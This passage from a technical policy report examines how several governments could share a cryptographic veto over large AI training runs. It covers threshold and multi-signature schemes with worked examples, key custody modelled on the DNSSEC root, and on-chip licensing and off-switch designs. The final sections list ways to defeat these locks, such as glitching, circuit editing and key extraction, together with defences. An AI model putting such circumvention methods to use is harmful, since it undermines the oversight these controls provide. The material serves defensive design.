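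That key was a weak barrier. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles alone. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. The agreement gave both governments the same veto, but Britain's was more secure because its crews staffed the sites.

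The veto also applied only to the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's bomber force, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 missiles to 15 minutes' readiness. According to Twigge and Scott, he apparently did not consult the American authorities, although the American unit in Britain must have known.

Thor was an easier case than AI chips because the keyholders were allies and refusing to launch a missile did not interrupt anyone's daily work. A country that trains AI models on its own territory would be in the British crews' position, since its people run the site and can prepare for a large run without anyone's approval. Under most of the proposals, the foreign keyholders would not have even one officer beside the chips.

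## Creating, splitting and guarding the keys

A foreign keyholder that has no one at the site of the chips can rely only on its private key. Its veto then depends on how the states created the keys and on whether anyone else can copy them.

### Separate signatures or a joint one

In the simpler construction, a multi-signature, each state makes its own key pair and the chip stores all the public keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program for this, in which the security processor computes a digital fingerprint of the proposed update and checks the attached signatures against it. The processor accepts the update once it has counted valid signatures from k different signers on its list.

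In a threshold signature, the states hold shares of a single private key and the chip stores a single public key. Any k states can together produce one ordinary signature. The chip does not store k, because fewer than k states cannot produce a signature.

A threshold signature saves the chip only a little work. The circuit that checks one signature is small and could check five in turn, and five elliptic-curve public keys, the usual compact kind, take up about 1,300 bits. The saving is negligible on a single security processor, but it might matter slightly in Petrie's off-switch, in which thousands of small blocks on each chip check licences independently.

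Separate signatures also record who approved, so if a secret extension leaked, they would expose the governments behind it. A threshold signature normally looks the same whichever states took part. *Introducing Pebble*, a July 2026 announcement by the vendor Silence Laboratories, describes an addition to threshold signing that records the signers inside a standard-format signature.

The same separate keys can serve both a lenient rule for everyday use and a strict one for the largest runs, but a threshold key has the number of holders who must agree (k) built in, so each rule would need its own threshold key.

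How easily the states can replace a keyholder depends on the chip. In a FlexHEG device, an approved update can change the list of signers. Petrie's off-switch has its public keys hardwired into the circuit, so no one can misconfigure them. If each state has a separate key on such a chip, the group of keyholders can't change until the chip wears out. Holders of a threshold key, however, could deal new shares to a new group without changing the public key.

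Separate signatures require the least trust during setup, because each state can make its key at home on its own equipment and share only the public half. They seem the better choice for three to five states and a chip that accepts updates. Threshold signatures are more useful where the public key cannot change, or where several parties act as a single keyholder, such as a bloc of small states that share a vote.

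### Splitting a secret

Threshold signatures build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. Real keys have about 76 digits, but the method is the same. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so we keep only the remainder after division by 17.

Someone draws a line that has the value 7 at x = 0 and a random slope, here 5:

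7 + 5x

The shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, reduced modulo 17. The United States gets 12, China gets 0 (from 17) and the European Union gets 5 (from 22).

Two points determine a line, so any two states can calculate its value at x = 0. From the points at 1 and 3, the formula is 3/2 of the first share minus 1/2 of the second. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The multipliers 3/2 and −1/2 therefore become 10 and 8, and the two states get

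12·10 + 5·8 = 160

which is 7 modulo 17. A single share reveals nothing. The American 12 is compatible with every secret from 0 to 16, each with a different slope. For larger values of k, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine.

In this basic version, whoever draws the line knows the secret key, and so does whoever puts the shares back together. Either could keep a copy and sign alone from then on, and the chips would accept every signature. Real schemes therefore never reassemble the key, and the safest ones never create it in one place either.

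### Making the key and signing with it

In distributed key generation, each state draws a random line, sends one point on it to each of the other two states, and keeps one itself. Each state then adds up the three numbers it holds.

| Line drawn by | Point for the United States | Point for China | Point for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 3 + x | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| China: 9 + 6x | 15 | 4 | 10 |
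| EU: 12 + 15x | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 24 + 22x, which is 7 + 5x modulo 17, so the totals are the same shares as before. The key is 7, but each state knows only what it contributed. Each state also publishes a public counterpart of each number in its line, as a public key is to a private one. The others use these to check the points they received and to calculate the joint public key.

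*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how to sign with such shares. In the first round, each signer picks two random one-time numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their public counterparts. In the second round, a coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of published values, from which each signer calculates a number called the challenge. The signer multiplies the challenge by its key share and its Shamir multiplier, adds a combination of its one-time numbers, and returns the result. The coordinator adds up the results.

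Suppose the United States and the European Union sign, the challenge is 4, and their one-time numbers combine to 6 for the United States and 9 for the European Union. The United States returns 6 + 4·10·12 = 486, which is 10 modulo 17. The European Union returns 9 + 4·8·5 = 169, which is 16 modulo 17. These add up to 26, which is 9 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 7 and a one-time number of 15 would get the same result, since 15 + 4·7 = 43 is also 9 modulo 17. Neither state learns the key, because the one-time numbers hide each state's part. A signer that reuses its one-time numbers can reveal its share, so it must delete them after signing.

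If a chosen signer refuses or returns a wrong number, the attempt fails. The coordinator can identify a wrong number and try again with other signers. Under a unanimity rule there are no other signers to try, so a refusal is a veto.

FROST is a published specification but not an internet standard. NIST, the American standards institute, still lists its 2022 notes on this type of threshold signature as a draft.

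Joint signing is better suited to approving a new ruleset every few months than to issuing operating licences. In Petrie's example, a million chips have a thousand blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day, which requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the states signed separately, each could automate its own signatures, but with FROST the computers of rival governments would have to exchange messages for every signature. The states could reduce the load by arranging a day's requests in a tree of digital fingerprints and signing only the fingerprint at the top. Each block would then need about 31 more fingerprints to confirm that the tree contained its request.

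### Theft, loss and backups

A hardware security module (HSM) is a protected device that stores a private key and uses it to sign data without revealing it. Petrie recommends certified HSMs and strict control over who can access them. An HSM makes a key hard to copy, but someone who gains control of the device may still be able to use it to sign.

A thief who can use k keys can issue unlimited licences that the chips cannot distinguish from real ones. If an update can change the list of signers, the thief could also remove the rightful keyholders. The leading country has the strongest motive to steal keys, and it needs to steal fewer than k because it already holds some.

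If the states lose so many keys that fewer than k remain, nobody can issue a licence again, and the chips stop for good once their current licences run out. This happens if one key is lost under a 3-of-3 rule, or two under a 2-of-3 rule. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, though each one gives a thief another target. Other governments also cannot tell whether a state has lost its key or is refusing to sign.

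States can guard threshold keys against slow theft, in which a spy copies one share this year and another the next, by refreshing their shares. They add a random line that is 0 at x = 0, such as 3x, which turns the shares 12, 0 and 5 into 15, 6 and 14. The new American and European shares still give 7, because 15·10 + 14·8 = 262, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. An old American share combined with a new European one gives 11, which is the wrong key. Refreshing works only if the states destroy their old shares. Two states that kept theirs could still sign together, even after the group had replaced one of them, and no state can prove that it kept no copy.

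Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. If the keys are hardwired, each new key requires changing part of the pattern the factory prints onto the silicon, so the batches would probably be large. A stolen hardwired key also stays valid for as long as the chips work, because nobody can remove it from them.

### The internet's root key

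The root key of the internet's Domain Name System has been in shared custody since 2010. The system translates website names into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures begins with this single key, which is for the system's top level, the root zone.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for this key. The key is stored in HSMs, and activating an HSM takes three of seven "crypto officers", who come from outside the organisations that run the root zone. Another seven people hold shares of a key that encrypts the backups, and recovering that key takes five of them. All seven must prove every year that they still have their shares. The policy publicly sets the PIN of every officer's smartcard to 11223344, so the PIN protects nothing, and security depends on who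 holds the cards and on the rooms. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, describes HSMs inside locked safes inside locked rooms.

At a key ceremony, the officers unlock the HSM and the staff sign the next set of keys for everyday use. According to *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, participants follow a script while cameras film from several angles, and organisers have streamed the ceremonies live since 2018. Each quarterly ceremony produces signatures for nine slots of about ten days each.

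States could copy parts of this arrangement. They could generate their keys before foreign witnesses, and each could sign a random test message every year to show that it still has its key. But they could not copy the whole arrangement. Both sites are in the United States, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) notes, and one organisation operates them. Each HSM also holds the whole signing key and enforces the three-of-seven rule itself. Only the key for the backups is split. Rival governments would be unlikely to let a complete key to everyone's AI chips be kept in Virginia. If each state instead kept its own key at home, filming could not prove that it had never made a copy.

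The officers' job also differs from a state's, because a state holds its key so that it can refuse to sign, while nobody expects an officer to withhold a smartcard for political advantage. In an emergency, IANA may produce extra signatures in advance and store them, which keeps the internet running if the officers cannot travel. Signing ahead is less safe for a state, because a state that signed a year's licences in advance would give up its veto for that year.

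### Keys fixed in silicon

IANA expects to use each root key for about five years and can then replace it, but a public key hardwired into a chip has to stay secure for as long as anyone runs the chip. The main long-term danger is a large quantum computer, which could work out the private key from the public key for older signature types, including elliptic-curve signatures, FROST and the RSA signatures that the root zone uses. The attacker would not have to steal anything from a government, because the public key is in every chip. Advances in AI may make this possible sooner.

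*Technical Options* therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures. Petrie would put blocks with different algorithms on the same chip, including some that use no public keys, so that breaking one algorithm would leave the other blocks locked.

NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is ML-DSA. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists ML-DSA signatures at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Five signatures of the middle size total under 17 kilobytes, which is trivial for a new ruleset, so a chip that checks separate signatures can use ML-DSA without modification.

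Threshold versions are much less mature. A signer using ML-DSA produces a candidate signature and, if it would leak information about the key, discards it and tries again. In a threshold version, the signers must decide together whether to discard a candidate that none of them is allowed to see. Cryptographers have found several ways to do this, each with a drawback for a shared veto.

The best fit for a few rival states is Mithril, which Celi, del Pino and colleagues present in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026). It works for up to six keyholders, needs no trusted dealer and stays secure against any colluding group smaller than k. In tests across continents, a signing attempt took less than a second, and each signer sent at most about a megabyte per signature. In *Pebble*, which describes a competing product, Silence Laboratories objects that Mithril's security proof relies on some heuristics.

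Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, in *Quorus* (2026), support any number of keyholders but assume that most of them are honest. That assumption rules out a veto for every state, since such a veto has to hold even when all the others collude. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, need fewer exchanges between signers, but the version that relies on no trusted hardware has the same weakness. It requires

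n ≥ 2k − 1

so it allows 2-of-3 and 3-of-5, but not 3-of-3 or 4-of-5. Even the bloc of 20 small states that signs when 11 agree would be one member short.

TALUS also limits each key to between about 8,000 and 16,000 signatures, after which the group needs a new public key. That is plenty for rulesets, but signing two billion licences a day would use up more than 100,000 keys a day. Kao and Chang suggest using a long-lived key only to sign short-lived working keys, which do the everyday signing. The first version of TALUS was insecure. The cryptographer Niot found two ways to recover the key, one of which used public check values like those in the key generation described above. Such values are safe for elliptic curves but not for ML-DSA.

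NIST issued its call for threshold schemes in January 2026 and had received 60 preliminary submissions by the autumn, including FROST, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. As of November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions, so standards are probably years away. Chip designers don't have to wait for them, because Mithril, Quorus and TALUS all produce signatures that an ordinary ML-DSA checker accepts. The scheme by Celi and colleagues can also split an existing key without changing the public key. A bloc could therefore start with one key in an HSM and divide it among its members later, though they would have to trust that nobody had copied it before then.

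## How the chip enforces the decision

Requiring a signature works only if the chips stop working without it. Engineers have published three main designs for doing this. Offline licensing changes only the chip's firmware. Embedded off-switches spread thousands of small locks across the silicon. FlexHEG puts a separate processor between the AI chip and everything connected to it.

In all of these designs, governments make the decision slowly, and the chip enforces it with quick checks. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, describes this division of labour. An authority signs a licence with a budget and an expiry date, and the chip counts its work against the budget without contacting anyone. The paper adds a ceiling, fixed in the hardware, that no licence can exceed. In a shared veto, the ceiling would limit the harm from any one forged licence.

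### Licences checked by firmware

Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version of offline licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, in which the chip checks the licence itself without connecting to the issuer. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

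The chip then works through four steps:

1. When the power comes on, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. It looks for a stored licence and checks the regulator's signature, the name of the chip and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the licensed cycles to a meter.
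4. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

The serial number prevents a replay attack, in which the owner feeds the chip the same licence again and again.

The design needs a chip with secure boot, rollback protection, and memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only go up, so the owner cannot reinstall firmware from before the lock existed. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has all three features, but could not tell how much of the protected memory is free.

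One secure way to record a used licence is to burn a microscopic fuse, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so the keyholders could not issue daily licences.

A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a single-use random number, called a nonce, when it starts and accept only a licence issued for that number. An old licence contains an old nonce, so it no longer works. The drawback is that the chip has to request a licence and wait for it every time it starts.

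Chip companies already sell something similar. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences that unlock functions of a processor. A government would have much more reason to attack the lock than Intel's customers do.

Petrie's licence is measured in clock cycles, which pass at the same rate whatever the chip is doing, so it is a general permission to operate. The H100 also has counters for FLOP, memory traffic and the data it exchanges with other chips, and a licence could limit these. Ansari considers using these counters the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined owner, since Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

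### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. O'Gara and colleagues summarise a scheme that Kulp and others published at RAND, an American research institute, in which the chip may fall to a reduced capacity. If each chip kept 1% of its speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do the work of 1,000 at full speed, and the 146-day training run in the earlier example would take 40 years. The operator could still run small jobs and move data off the machines.

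But a country with a million H100s throttled to 1% would still have the equivalent of 10,000 at full speed. If the chips worked together efficiently, they could train a model at GPT-4's scale in about two months. Treaty drafters would have to choose the percentage with a country's whole stock in mind.

O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could also limit just one of its abilities. Slowing only the links between chips would probably suit a shared veto best, because large training runs depend on those links, while jobs that fit on a single chip hardly use them.

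### The manufacturer's signature

In offline licensing, the chip would check a second or third state's signature in step 2. The firmware already contains the regulator's public key, so it could contain three public keys and require a valid signature for each. Petrie suggests a similar defence against a leaked key, in which several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, would sign each licence.

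However, those public keys are part of the firmware, which only the manufacturer signs. Nvidia could release a version with different keys, or with no licence check at all, and the chips would accept it as long as its version number was high enough. A government that could compel Nvidia, or steal its signing key, could do the same. Since Nvidia is an American company, the United States could bypass every other state's veto. To close this gap, the chip would have to require foreign signatures on the firmware as well. Without them, offline licensing is much better suited to its original purpose of enforcing American export controls on foreign buyers than to restraining the United States.

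A careless release could do similar damage. If a signed version has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, any chip that has not moved past that version can keep running it indefinitely.

The other keyholders therefore need evidence of which firmware each chip is running. In remote attestation, the chip reports facts about itself, such as its firmware version and the oldest version it would accept, and signs the report with a private key that no other chip has. The verifier checks the signature against a list of public keys recorded at the factory. Google already checks the chips in its data centres remotely, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the American think tank CNAS. A chip's signed report could also show that its owner has used its licences and is not saving them in case a keyholder later refuses.

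Attestation is only as reliable as the factory's list of chips. A false entry would let someone pass off a computer as a chip that does not exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

Firmware checks the licence in one place, so an attacker only has to defeat that check once per chip. Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, repeats the check in thousands of security blocks. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding two numbers or sending a packet of data left or right. If the blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

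Every block has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise, and a controller on the chip passes it to the owner, who sends it to the authorities. They return a licence signed for that nonce. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it performs. It stops when the allowance reaches zero.

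A replay would work only if a block happened to produce an old nonce again. Petrie's example of a million chips with a thousand blocks each would use 3.65 × 10¹² licences in five years, not the 36 × 10¹² that the paper gives. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then

3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

which is even smaller than Petrie's estimate, so the conclusion stands. Even if the owners restarted all billion blocks every second for a year, the chance of a single match would be about one in three billion. That match would unlock one block out of the thousand on its chip.

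The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator and other parts bring each block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The design work would cost more than the silicon. Engineers would have to place the blocks so that every useful route through the chip passes through them, without delaying the signals around them. The chip's designer would have to cooperate, and nobody can add the blocks to existing chips.

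### Putting several states' keys into the blocks

Petrie leaves multi-party licence approval to future work. Each block would have to check the foreign signatures itself, because the design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted.

A joint signature would work with the blocks as they are, but separate signatures would require each block to count the valid ones.

The states could also divide the blocks among themselves. A third of the blocks would accept only American licences, a third only Chinese ones and a third only European ones. Each block would check only one signature, but the chip needs all its blocks, so any one state could stop it by withholding its licence. This works only if the rule is that every state must agree. It also makes cheating easier. If the United States wanted to break the locks on its own chips, it could license its own third and would have to defeat only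 the rest.

Some of Petrie's backup blocks would have to be divided among the states anyway. These use no public keys and instead check the licence against secret information stored on the chip. Anyone who knows the secret can issue a licence, so if all three governments knew it, each could approve a run alone. For each state to have a veto, it would need its own block with its own secret.

Like Petrie's firmware design, the off-switch cannot single out one training run, because it counts operations without identifying which job they belong to. Petrie mentions licences for particular workloads or model weights as a possible extension.

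### A separate processor on the data path

FlexHEG is the only one of the three designs that tries to apply different rules to different jobs. Its guarantee processor would ideally sit on the path that all data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip. *Technical Options* calls a component in this position an interlock. It can inspect what is sent to the chip and block it. Engineers also don't have to understand or trust the chip's internal design, which should make the interlock easier to adapt to different manufacturers' chips.

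Encryption between chips lets the keyholders veto a single training run. At the start, the developer declares which chips will send data to which others. The guarantee processor beside each chip requests permission from an outside approval system, and receives a certificate along with the public keys of the approved chips. It then creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to those chips, so no others can read the data. If the keyholders withhold the certificate, the chips cannot form the large cluster, but they can still run any smaller jobs the rules allow.

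Foreign signatures could go on this certificate, on an operating licence or on a new ruleset. *Technical Options* already includes a program that counts signatures for rulesets, and the same program could check certificates and licences. The number of signatures required could depend on the change. For instance, a majority might be enough to adjust a limit within a fixed range, while replacing the whole ruleset might require more.

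The main weakness of offline licensing is that the manufacturer could remove the lock alone. The guarantee processor would prevent this by accepting new firmware only with signatures from the agreed number of states. Nvidia would still control the AI chip's own firmware, but the interlock does not rely on that firmware.

The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, because its licences and rulesets expire on set dates. If it counted cycles instead, an owner could leave chips idle and save the unused time for later. Each licence would name the oldest ruleset it permits, so if an owner ignored a new ruleset, the next licence would not work.

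### What the data path costs

The closer the guarantee processor is to the AI chip's core, the more data it must encrypt. *Technical Options* makes a rough estimate for the H100, assuming about 75 operations per byte.

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the rest of the server | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| Fast links to neighbouring chips | 900 GB | 3% |
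| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

Dedicated circuits might do better than this estimate, but the estimate leaves out delays, which can matter as much as the volume of computation when thousands of chips wait for one another. Ansari says no published work has addressed how much overhead would come from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor.

The report's own guess is that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1% or 2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political backing. By that standard, developers seem likely to accept encrypting the links between chips if a regulation required it, but encrypting the memory would probably take a treaty with strong government support.

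*Technical Options* favours a cheaper place for enforcement, the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Other companies could supply a modified card without redesigning the AI chip, and existing cards already encrypt data at up to 100 gigabytes a second. However, Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips by fast links that bypass the card, so it would not detect data sent between those chips. This may be acceptable for a run that uses thousands of chips, because the racks have to exchange data over the network, where the cards could count or block it.

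### One renewal in a cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, each with 1,000 off-switch blocks that need new licences twice a day. The United States, China and the European Union must all sign each licence. At each renewal, the chips produce 100 million nonces of 16 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes, which the data centre sends to all three governments. Each government decides whether the cluster may continue and, if it agrees, signs a licence for every nonce. The data centre receives 19 gigabytes of 64-byte signatures, and the controllers pass each licence to the right block. If all the licences arrive on time, training does not pause.

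Offline licensing and FlexHEG need only one licence for each chip. A renewal for the whole cluster would take about 25 megabytes.

The difference matters most at air-gapped sites, which developers cut off from outside networks to protect their models. With offline licensing, the owner can e-mail the regulator a list of chips from another computer and bring the licences in on a disk. *Technical Options* suggests delivering FlexHEG licences through a data diode, a one-way data connection. In both cases the chip uses its own memory or clock to reject old licences, so it doesn't need to send anything out.

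Off-switches with random nonces have to send data out at every licence renewal. Petrie estimates this at about 10 kilobytes per chip and accepts that it may worry operators of air-gapped sites. They would have reason to worry, because nobody can distinguish a random number from well-encrypted data. A block with a hidden flaw could send out stolen information as its nonces and still accept the licences that came back. Over a 146-day run, this cluster would send out about 470 gigabytes of nonces, which is more than the 405 gigabytes needed to store the weights of Meta's largest Llama 3 model at one byte each.

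Petrie also describes blocks that make each nonce from a fixed identity and a counter instead of a random number. About 2,000 fuses in each block would cover daily licences for five years. An authority that knew each counter's position could predict the nonces, so an air-gapped site might not need to send them out.

### Lost connections and restarts

A block adds each new licence to its remaining allowance. The keyholders could therefore grant three days' work at the start and top it up twice a day. If someone cut the data centre's cable, training could continue for three days while engineers repaired the cable.

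Training would also continue for three days after a refusal. That is 2% of the 146-day run, but more than a third of the eight-day run that could be done with 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The same protection against accidents therefore weakens the keyholders' veto more as chips get faster.

Restarts are a more frequent problem, because an off-switch loses its allowance whenever the power goes off. While training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every 27 minutes. Many would not involve switching a chip off, but each chip that did lose power, and each replacement for a broken one, would need 1,000 new licences from three governments before it could join the run.

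No government could have officials consider each of these requests. Each government would have to approve the run once and let a computer sign for restarts, which means keeping a working key online, where it is easier to steal. The developer could reduce the number of urgent requests by keeping licensed spare chips switched on. But after a power cut at the whole site, every block would start from zero, and one slow government could hold up the cluster without formally refusing anything.

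Under offline licensing, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it restarts, but it can store several licences and start on the next. An owner with a month of stored licences can then ignore the keyholders for a month. FlexHEG handles restarts best, if its clock keeps running without outside power, because a licence that expires on Friday is still valid after a restart on Wednesday.

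### When the lock itself fails

A faulty lock can stop lawful work even when every government has signed. The example cluster has 100 million off-switch blocks. If one in a million fails each year, and a single failed block makes a chip unusable, the developer loses about 100 chips a year, which is few compared with ordinary breakdowns. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the loss would be about 1,000 chips a year.

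An error in the design would be much worse, because every block of that type would contain it and a firmware update can't change a circuit. Petrie expects the usual tests for chip components to reduce this risk. Mixing several kinds of block helps against attackers, but it would not help against design errors, because a chip that needs all its blocks fails if any one kind is faulty.

A FlexHEG device's secure enclosure can raise false alarms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low rate could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had its own enclosure, and each gave one false alarm a century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If the enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the chip, the owner would also lose a chip with each false alarm. The software that classifies jobs can make mistakes too. If it stops a lawful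 job, the developer might have to reveal what the job does to get it running again.

### How long each would take to build

Most of the published estimates assume that chip companies cooperate, and none covers the time governments would need to agree on the keys.

| Design | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | 3 months | Proof of concept |
| | 6 months | More robust version |
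| | Within a year | Deployment on suitable chips |
| Security module on new chips | 18 months to 4 years | Development by leading firms |
| FlexHEG, added to existing hardware | 2 to 4 years | Deployment, if integration is easy |
| FlexHEG, built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Until these chips replace older ones at the frontier |

Petrie's 2024 figures for firmware are rough because the details of the chips are not public. Petrie argues that the work should be simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as Nvidia did on some of its chips in 2021, because the firmware does not have to recognise what a job is for. But Ansari's 2026 survey still cites a lack of working prototypes for on-chip mechanisms.

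CNAS's proposed security module would block any chip that lacked valid firmware or a current licence. Off-switches have no published schedule, but they also need new chips, so they are unlikely to arrive much sooner than the module.

*Technical Options* lists four projects for FlexHEG: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, an accurate record of what the chips compute, and software to check that record against the rules. Its estimates total 52 to about 92 person-years of work, not counting the final integration. A few dozen engineers could do that in two or three years, and the report suggests a budget of $10 million to $100 million. An existing prototype measures a chip's power use but is far from being able to control its data.

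Product cycles take longer than the engineering. Building FlexHEG into all the leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. The report's own target for large-scale deployment was 2027.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, may speed up part of this work by requiring a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. The industry's trade association has called such tracking potentially infeasible, but Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under one option in the bill, chips would respond to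 location signals. For those responses to be trustworthy, each chip needs a protected private key, which remote attestation also requires. The bill may not do the same for licence checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves chip throttling to a feasibility study.

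## Protecting the lock from the chip's owner and maker

The lock in a shared veto has to hold against the chips' owner, whereas most security hardware protects the owner from outsiders. A bank, for example, wants its security module to keep thieves away from its keys. The owner of the chips keeps them in its own building for years and can take some apart to learn how to unlock the rest. If the owner is a government that leads in AI, its own companies may have designed the chips, and it could then know the lock better than the foreign keyholders do.

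### Who the attackers are

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms trying to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Existing features such as secure boot can block many of these attacks, but Nvidia built them to keep cloud customers apart, and they do not protect a chip from someone with physical access to it. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack some chips with commercially available equipment. States can rewire circuits inside a chip or arrange for the factory to alter chips before delivery.

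Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to withstand a secret $1 billion project by a group outside government, and calls an open attack by a state the "ambitious" case. A shared veto has to be designed for the ambitious case, because it restrains states.

In one respect, the veto is easier to protect than a secret. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of a protected system, but must compromise a large number to break the rules on AI development. An attacker who wants to run a forbidden training job must therefore find a method that works on thousands of devices.

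### Leaving evidence or stopping the chip

Tamper-evident hardware shows an inspector that somebody has interfered with it, while tamper-responsive hardware detects the interference and disables the chip. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for states, and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material.

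Evidence of tampering works well against a state that wants to cheat in secret. To run a large job, the owner would have to open the locks on much of a cluster. If it had opened half of them, an inspector who checked ten random chips would find all ten intact only about once in 1,000 visits. If it had opened only 1%, a random sample of 300 chips would still include at least one of them 95% of the time. These figures assume that every intrusion leaves a mark and that the owner lets the inspectors in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but that it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

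A state that breaks the treaty openly does not mind leaving evidence. Inspectors would find damaged casings, or be shut out of the site, while the chips kept training. The other governments would be no better off than under verification alone. Ansari's standard therefore suits a treaty that relies on punishment better than a shared veto. *Technical Options* also concludes that a commitment about future use needs hardware that disables the chip.

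The lock only has to hold long enough for the keyholders to act. If opening 100,000 chips takes a year and the keyholders notice within the first month, they have at least 11 months to respond. The useful measure of a lock is therefore how long a state would need to open thousands of chips once it had stopped hiding the attempt.

### Attacks and defences

Petrie lists the main ways to attack an off-switch, and most of them apply to the other designs too.

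| Attack | What the attacker does | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Logic flaw | Finds a mistake in the design, such as a route through the chip that no lock controls | Audit the layout and put several locks on every route |
| Glitching | Disturbs the chip with a voltage change or a laser so that a check gives the wrong answer | Vary the timing of checks, and cancel the chip's allowance if a detector senses the disturbance |
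| Circuit editing | Cuts or rewires the circuit with a focused beam of ions | Put the lock's transistors right beside ones the chip needs, and use many locks |
| Secret extraction | Reads a stored key, or infers it from the chip's power use or radio emissions | Store only public keys, or give every lock a different secret |
| Supply-chain change | Alters the design or the manufacturing process | Audit the design and take a sample of finished chips apart |

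The attacks differ most in how easily an attacker can repeat them. A state that finds a logic flaw can use it on every chip with the same design. According to *Technical Options*, a state in open breach might assign thousands of experts to finding one. A stolen secret is equally reusable if many chips share it. Glitching and circuit editing usually take equipment and working time for each chip, so the number of locks an attacker must break matters much more for these attacks.

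### Many small locks or one strong casing

To get past Petrie's off-switch, an attacker has to defeat thousands of locks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Suppose that editing one lock takes an hour and has a 1% chance of ruining the chip. With one lock on each of 100,000 chips, a state with 100 machines could finish in about six weeks and would keep 99,000 working chips. With 1,000 locks on each chip, the job would take 1,000 machines more than 11 years. Only about four chips in the whole cluster would survive, because the chance of 1,000 successful edits in a row is

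0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

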